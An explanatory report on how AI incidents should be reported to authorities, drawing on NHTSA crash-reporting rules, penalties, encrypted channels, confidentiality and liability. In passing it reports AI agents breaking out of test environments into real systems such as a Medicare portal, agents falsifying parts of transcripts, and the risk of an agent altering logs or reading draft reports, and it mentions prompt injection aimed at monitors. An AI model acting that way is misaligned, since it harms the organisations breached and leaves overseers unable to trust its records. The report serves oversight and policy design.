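A deadline should depend on how long people remain exposed, which can be much longer than the attack lasts. An agent might steal a password in two seconds, and the password might work for another six months. The Medicare portal stayed online for weeks after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion.

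### The crash order for automated driving

In 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lengthened a reporting deadline for AI systems and explained its reasons, which regulators seldom do. Since 2021, it has required named companies to report crashes involving *driver-assistance systems* that can steer and control speed while the human driver stays responsible. The requirement also covers *automated driving systems*, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions.

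Companies used to have one or five days to report, depending on the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, abolished the one-day track:

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| Crash involving either technology, with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 calendar days after notice |
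| Crash involving automated driving after which a truck towed a vehicle away | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Certain less serious crashes involving automated driving | 15th day of the month after notice |
| Important new information about a crash on the five-day track | 15th day of the month after the company receives it |

The monthly track gives companies very different amounts of time. A company that hears about a minor crash on 1 March has 45 days to report it, but one that hears about a crash on 31 March has only 15, because both reports are due on 15 April. The difference hardly matters for minor crashes, and batching the reports makes the work easier for everyone.

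NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the changes reduce burdens and focus on information critical to safety. The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down 39% from 31,319. But the longer deadline was only one of several changes. For example, companies no longer have to file an empty report after a month without crashes, or update a report at fixed intervals when nothing has changed. The hours are estimates, and the breakdown doesn't show how many the longer deadline saves. They also don't show whether the longer deadline made any investigation start later.

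NHTSA estimates that writing a report takes only two hours of work out of the five days allowed, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The rest of the time is for finding the people and the data. An AI developer could probably write a first notice just as quickly if its staff had agreed beforehand who would do it.

First reports also seem to need few corrections. The agency expects companies to update about 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving. These figures support early reporting, but they don't apply directly to AI agents. A crash has an obvious time and place, and automated cars carry many sensors, whereas an agent may have worked for days across several companies' systems. The figures also count only updates, so they miss errors that nobody noticed.

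NHTSA kept its deadline of five calendar days when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, asked for five business days. It replied that companies can file early to avoid working at the weekend. It also rejected calls for independent verification because that would delay the reports and make them more burdensome. The five days start when a company has notice of an alleged crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if nobody has verified it. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh, and it can investigate later whether the allegation is true.

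This combination of an early starting point and a moderate deadline is worth copying for AI. A deadline of five days after an allegation can produce a report sooner than a deadline of 24 hours after a lawyer's determination. Removing the one-day track is harder to recommend, because a fault in one car's software may be present in thousands of others. The agency could have kept that track only for crashes that suggest a shared fault.

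The length of the deadline made no difference to the worst delays. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed numerous reports "several months or more" after the crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. A month later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed 123 reports and asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also asked about system outages and about crashes that customers had mentioned in claims but Tesla might never have reported.

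If Tesla's explanation is right, the failure was in detection. A company whose systems don't pass on crash data will miss a five-day deadline as well as a one-day deadline. Late medical-device reports show the same pattern, since most arrived months after the deadline. An authority may therefore gain more from checking a company's reporting system once a year than from shortening its deadline by a day.

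Voluntary reporting and news coverage would be slower still. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected from the media between July 2014 and February 2025, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The typical delay may have been shorter, since a few very old cases can raise a mean a lot, but a warning system could not rely on reports that arrive this late.

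### Penalties for late reports

A deadline is hard to enforce without a penalty, and the penalties for late AI reports vary widely. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty for failing to do so.

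New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. When the governor signed the act, her office announced limits of $1 million and $3 million, which match those in Illinois. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

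How a penalty for late reporting grows matters more than its size. California's law sets the same $1 million ceiling for a report that is a day late and one that is a year late. A court can consider severity, but a company that has already missed the deadline may see little reason to hurry. The crash order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation for each day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, so a company that is already late still has a reason to file immediately. One late report could cost up to $808,000 after 29 days, pass California's limit on the 36th day and reach $10.2 million after a year.

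Daily penalties can also discourage a company from looking through its old records. Tesla gave the source of some of the late crash reports as an "Internal Data Process Review", so it seems to have found at least part of the backlog itself. If every such discovery led to the maximum penalty, another company might decide not to review its records.

An AI law could count the daily penalty from when staff had good reason to suspect an incident, and reduce it for companies that find and report their own overdue cases. A company that knew and kept quiet should pay the full amount. To tell these companies apart, the authority needs the date of the first internal alert and evidence of who saw it, both of which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide. A company that files an incomplete report on time should not be penalized for the gaps if it labels them honestly and fills them when it can.

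## How reports are sent and kept confidential

A report can meet its deadline and still warn no one if it goes somewhere no one is checking. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare intrusion to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread until staff made their daily check. Anyone could have written to that inbox claiming to be OpenAI, so staff also had to decide whether to believe the email.

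### What a channel has to do

A good reporting channel:

- shows the authority who is reporting;
- keeps the contents secret from everyone else;
- returns a receipt with the time and a case number;
- works at any hour;
- still works when an intruder, or the AI system itself, can read the reporter's network.

A forged report could lead a hospital to switch off a system that was working properly. The simplest protection is for developers to register a phone number in advance, so that the authority can check a report by calling that number instead of the one in the report. Developers can also add a *digital signature*, a short code that their computer calculates from the report using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the developer and that nobody has changed the report since.

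A receipt lets the developer prove that it met the deadline, and the case number lets the authority match later reports to the first one. NASA returns a time-stamped slip to pilots partly as proof of filing. If the receipt includes a hash of the file that arrived, neither side can dispute what the report contained. But an automatic receipt proves only that a computer has the report. California's law gives a developer that discovers an imminent danger at 8 pm on a Friday until 8 pm on Saturday to warn someone, and the warning is useless if nobody reads it until Monday. An authority that takes urgent reports therefore needs a staffed phone line as well as a portal.

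### Two kinds of encryption

*Encryption in transit* scrambles a report while it travels between two computers, which stops anyone on the network between them from reading it. The receiving server can still read it. This is a particular weakness of email, because a copy usually stays in both the sender's and the recipient's mailbox, where an intruder can find it months later.

*Encryption to the recipient's key* keeps the report locked until the authority opens it:

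1. The authority creates a pair of keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The developer's computer makes up a random one-time key and encrypts the report with it.
3. The computer encrypts the one-time key with the authority's public key, then sends both.
4. The authority uses its secret key to recover the one-time key, which opens the report.

The one-time key makes it easy to send the same report to several authorities. A developer reporting to both the EU's AI Office and a Belgian cybersecurity team encrypts the report once with it, then encrypts the key separately for each recipient.

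This kind of encryption doesn't hide an email's sender, recipient or subject line, so a subject like "Agent still inside St Mary's Hospital" would disclose the incident. If an attacker replaces the published key with his own, he can read every report encrypted with it. The developer should therefore check the key with the authority by phone before any incident. The authority also needs more than one person who can open reports, or a warning could go unread while an official is on holiday.

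### When the AI system can read the report

Encryption doesn't protect a report while someone is writing it, because an agent with access to staff email, shared documents or chat can read the draft. There is no known public case of an agent using a draft report against its operator, but METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. An agent that learned which logs investigators wanted might be able to alter them before the investigators saw them.

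Until staff have confirmed that the agent is contained, they should write the report on a device that has never been on the affected network, and send it over a mobile connection or read it out by phone. They need the authority's phone number and public key stored outside that network. They also shouldn't ask the model involved, or another copy of it, to draft the report. These precautions slow reporting and are unnecessary for most incidents, such as a recruitment system that discriminates.

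An authority that receives an agent's transcript as evidence also takes a risk if it asks an AI assistant for a summary, because the transcript may contain a prompt injection. The federal practices of October 2026 similarly advise operators to treat a monitored model's output as possibly containing attacks on the monitor, according to National Law Review. The authority should open such files on an isolated machine, and any AI tool it uses there should be unable to send messages or change records.

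### Sending the least dangerous detail first

A first notice doesn't need to contain anything that would help an attacker. Suppose again that an agent has entered the servers of a Belgian cloud company. The developer could divide what it knows into four messages:

| Message | Contents | How the developer sends it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Who is reporting, when the agent got in, whether it is still active, a phone number | Portal or phone | The authority and the cloud company (AMBER) |
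| Technical warning | Network addresses, accounts used, times | Encrypted to each recipient's key | The same two organisations (AMBER) |
| Evidence | Transcripts, full logs, a working copy of the attack | Encrypted upload, to an investigator who has asked for it | Named people only (RED) |
| Lesson | The type of weakness and the repair that worked | Industry group, then publication | Other developers (GREEN), then everyone (CLEAR) |

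The colours come from the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of labels that cybersecurity teams use to show how widely a recipient may share information. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. The labels work by agreement, so they don't stop a careless recipient from forwarding a file.

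The developer can keep the evidence until an investigator is ready to receive it, provided that the notice includes a hash of the files.

The cloud company is an exception to this order because it can't fix a vulnerability without knowing where it is. It therefore needs the most dangerous detail on the first day, while a state office that will only record the incident may never need it. The developer should send each detail first to whoever can use it to prevent harm.

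### The channels that exist

The authorities that receive AI incident reports have published little about how they protect them.

| Channel | State of the channel | What is public about its security |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Formal portal open by May 2026 | The office calls the portal secure and reports confidential |
| New York's RAISE Portal | Open for registration since 10 November 2026; reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027 | Users must log in |
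| EU AI Office and national authorities | The AI Office already receives reports on general-purpose models | The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't specify the technology |
| CISA | Open for cybersecurity incidents | Optional sign-in, incident number, tracking, a separate route for malicious files |
| NIST and the NSA | Voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses | No reporting address or encryption key in the NSA's announcement |
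| White House process | In design | No technical details |

California accepts reports from developers and the public through the same portal, reached by a link or a QR code. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives no details of encryption, receipts or staffed hours. The text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces requires Cal OES to take "all necessary" precautions with developers' summaries of catastrophic risk, but the passage about incident reports contains no similar duty. This is odd because an incident report may describe an attack that still works. Both go through the same portal, so in practice they may get the same protection.

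New York's portal belongs to a new state office for digital governance, and large developers must register there by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Registration gives the office a contact at each company before an incident happens. If the office also gives each company a phone number and a public key when it registers, that will solve much of the problem of verifying identities.

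Neither California nor New York has a dedicated channel for the 24-hour warning of imminent danger. The developer must choose an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* and the New York statute that Bot Mutiny quotes. A police officer who takes such a call at night or on a weekend may not know about the law. Developers should keep a list of duty officers who have agreed to take these calls, and the states could publish one.

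In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. Each member state can decide how to meet these requirements, so a developer that sells in all 27 may face a different arrangement in each when Article 73 takes practical effect.

CISA's general form for cybersecurity incidents has more of the features that an AI channel needs. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes options to report without signing in or by email, which would help someone who has lost access to their accounts. However, a control incident that breaches no computer system, such as an unauthorised payment, doesn't fit a cybersecurity form. Under the federal practices, reports about such incidents go to NIST and the NSA. In the announcement, the NSA (2026)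 gives contact details for its press office but not for incident reports.

The NIST centre that receives voluntary incident reports relies on companies' candour, and they may share less if they suspect that political staff can see what they send. Staff at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone has passed on or misused a company's report.

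### The White House process

The White House is designing a separate channel. Its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process through which AI companies can tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer notes that the task force also covers *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards, whereas the federal practices focus on agents that exceed their limits without being told to.

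CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael discussed his progress at a meeting on 12 November. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. For now, a developer reporting an incident in the United States could reasonably contact a state office, CISA, NIST, the NSA and the task force. Nobody has publicly explained how those five will compare the reports they receive. The new process would help most if it gave developers one place to report and forwarded each report to the other bodies.

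### Employees, the public, researchers and victims

Developers don't always report incidents, so authorities also need to hear from other people. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, even though a finance clerk, for example, may be the first to notice what an AI agent has been buying. The Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

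Removing a name may not protect the person who reports. If only four engineers saw a log entry, quoting it to the company narrows the suspects to four. An authority should paraphrase such details before contacting the company, and the employee should report from a personal phone rather than a work laptop. The channel should also let the authority ask an anonymous reporter questions. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, uses encryption and lets people answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

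Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both California and New York. California asks everyone for the same four items, including the reasons the event qualifies under the law. A nurse who sees a dispatch system ignoring orders can't be expected to know whether it runs on a frontier model or whether the event meets a statutory definition. The form would work better if she could describe what she saw and leave the office to decide whether the event qualifies.

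CNA reports that independent researchers discovered some of the 2026 incidents before the companies disclosed them. Such researchers rarely have the company's logs, and they may have found the problem through tests the company didn't permit. A promise from the company not to sue researchers who test carefully and report promptly would encourage more of them to come forward.

The federal practices advise operators to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents to them. This works only if the victim knows whose agent was responsible. A company that sees a strange login can't tell whether it came from OpenAI's agent, Google's agent or a human thief. An authority could take the victim's report and ask each developer to search its logs for the network address the login came from.

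The victim has to decide whether the developer's message is genuine, and "Our AI has broken into your servers, please reply urgently" sounds very much like fraud. The developer should never ask for passwords or include a link to click, and it can ask the national cybersecurity agency to vouch for it. According to National Law Review, operators following the practices should also notify organisations whose systems an agent used only to reach another target, and give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts.

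### Sharing between companies

An authority may take weeks to turn a report into a warning, whereas a developer can tell its competitors the same day. The Frontier Model Forum's channel covers three subjects, with examples in the NIST workshop slides:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data;
- threats to models, such as signs that an attacker is trying to steal one;
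- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

A faulty test environment doesn't clearly fit any of these three subjects, though it might count as a weakness. Such faults let models from four companies into real systems during tests by the same contractor. The Forum could add containment failures as a fourth subject and ask members to name the contractor and test software involved.

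In July 2026, the US federal government announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could reach hospitals and power companies that the Forum's channel leaves out. But CNA reports that the US law protecting much of this sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December 2026. Without it, companies would have less protection from claims that their defensive monitoring broke wiretapping rules, and their lawyers would have good reason to advise sharing less.

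### What the public can see

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public can't get them on request, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows for California and Bot Mutiny for New York. California may give reports to legislators and the governor, but officials can redact them, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get annual summaries of anonymised and combined information, which California must begin by January 2027 and New York in 2028.

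Some secrecy is justified because a report may explain how to repeat an attack on a system that nobody has fixed, name a victim who has asked for privacy, or reveal how a company trains its models. Companies will also write more openly if competitors and journalists can't request the report. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), voluntary reports to CISA can get similar protection under a federal programme for critical infrastructure information.

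But these reasons don't justify keeping whole reports secret forever. An attack method is much less dangerous once everyone affected has repaired the weakness, and most trade secrets don't concern when the company noticed an incident or whom it told. The public also has a strong claim to know whether the authority did its job. Much of what Australians know about the Medicare intrusion comes from documents tabled in parliament, including that the government took days to pass the news on.

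Anonymised summaries also work badly when there are few reports. NASA receives about 120,000 reports a year, so it can describe one without identifying the pilot. If California receives three AI reports in a year and describes one as "an agent that entered a hosting company during a cybersecurity test", people in the industry will know whose it was. Publishing only the number of reports would avoid this, but readers would learn nothing about what happened.

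A better rule would be to publish a short account of each incident after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the authority finds that a particular detail is still dangerous. The account would name the developer and give the dates, the kind of limit the system breached, the harm and the repair. It would leave out transcripts and working attacks. The authority would have to justify each extension in writing, so that no one could keep citing security to hide an embarrassing delay.

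### Candour and liability

Exempting a report from records requests doesn't stop anyone from using it in court, so a developer can save money by not reporting an incident. Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody else has noticed, and reporting it would cost $1 million in penalties and lawsuits. If the developer hides it, there is a one in ten chance that someone will find out, and the cost would then be $3 million. Hiding the incident costs $300,000 on average, so a developer that considers only money won't report it.

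Suppose, for illustration, that a company that hides an incident has a one in ten chance of being caught. Reporting then leaves the company better off on average only if its losses from being caught would be more than ten times its losses from reporting. Lawmakers can raise the penalty for hiding incidents, make discovery more likely or reduce the losses from reporting. A safe harbour reduces the losses from reporting, and GovAI recommends that governments pilot the idea.

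Critics object that a safe harbour would protect negligence. Whether it would depends on what the safe harbour covers. Suppose a developer learns in March that its test machines are connected to the internet and does nothing. In June, its agent breaks into a clinic, and the company reports the break-in the next day.

| What the safe harbour protects | Result for the developer |
|---|---|
| The company's conduct | It escapes any penalty, although it ignored the danger for three months |
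| Part of the penalty | It pays less because it reported promptly |
| Only the words of the report | A court can't use the report as evidence but can use the emails from March |

Protecting the reported conduct would be a mistake, because a developer could ignore known dangers as long as it reported incidents quickly. Protecting only the report avoids most of this problem, and the clinic could still sue for its losses. This protection is weaker than it looks, since a lawyer could learn from the report which emails to ask for. But extending it to everything the report mentions would let a company keep its worst emails out of court by putting them in the report. A reduced penalty and protection for the report's own words seem the best starting point. Neither should apply to deliberate violations or to reports that leave out facts the company knew.

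The White House has already moved towards reducing liability, but accounts differ on whose liability it would reduce. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a request that regulators not punish companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, reports in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that agencies would limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

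A hospital that has reasonable defences but is breached by a new kind of attacker is a victim, and punishing it would mostly discourage it from asking for help. A developer whose agent attacked the hospital, however, was in the best position to prevent the attack. In October, Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Relief that covered developers would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

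Legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, can also keep information from an authority. National Law Review notes that the federal practices don't mention privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a log doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. But the most useful document is often the engineers' frank analysis of what went wrong, and a company may keep that with its lawyers and send the authority a less candid version.

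In American courts, a company that gives a privileged document to the government usually loses the right to withhold it from other people. A law could preserve that right when a company sends an analysis to the authority. Congress included this protection in CIRCIA, the US cybersecurity reporting law, and also barred courts from admitting the reports as evidence. State AI laws could copy both provisions without excusing anyone from liability for negligence.

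### What happens after a report arrives

The office that receives a report has to decide how urgent it is. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report list this sorting, called *triage*, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Imagine that three reports arrive on the same morning:

- An agent is still active inside a payroll company.
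- A patient died three weeks ago after advice from a dosing tool, which the developer has since withdrawn.
- An agent found a flaw in test software that several AI companies use, but a control stopped it.

An office that sorted these three reports only by harm would take them in the wrong order. The payroll case needs a phone call within minutes. The flaw in the test software needs a warning to the other companies that day, even though it hurt nobody. The death is the most serious and deserves the deepest investigation, but that tool no longer endangers anyone, so the investigator can start in the afternoon.

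Triage should also include checking for reports of linked attacks. According to Pogorelec and Mascellino, CISA changed its form in November 2026 partly to help analysts find these links, and it now asks for more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. If an agent breaks into five companies, their reports may seem unrelated until someone notices the same technique and network address in each.

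The authority then needs someone who can investigate. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its workshop slides against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. A state office with no one who can read an agent's transcript will have to accept the developer's explanation or pay an outside expert to check it. In the visa case, Clayton said that the task force immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. That response was quick, but it was not an independent investigation of the cause.

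An office that can't handle a case must be able to pass it on. California may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). That list doesn't include foreign governments or private victims. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare intrusion to California in August, the state might have had to ask the US government to tell the Australian government. Lawmakers should let the office warn anyone in danger, wherever they are, giving each person only the details they need.

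Finally, other developers need to hear what went wrong. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans a community of interest for managing AI incidents, which would share lessons and hold practice exercises. Hoefer says evaluators could turn reported behaviour into tests, and insurers could learn which controls reduce risk. Both need specific findings, such as "the agent reached the live site because the practice form failed to load", rather than an annual count of incidents. The authority should also tell the reporter what it did with the report, because a company that never hears back has little reason to send more than the law requires next time.
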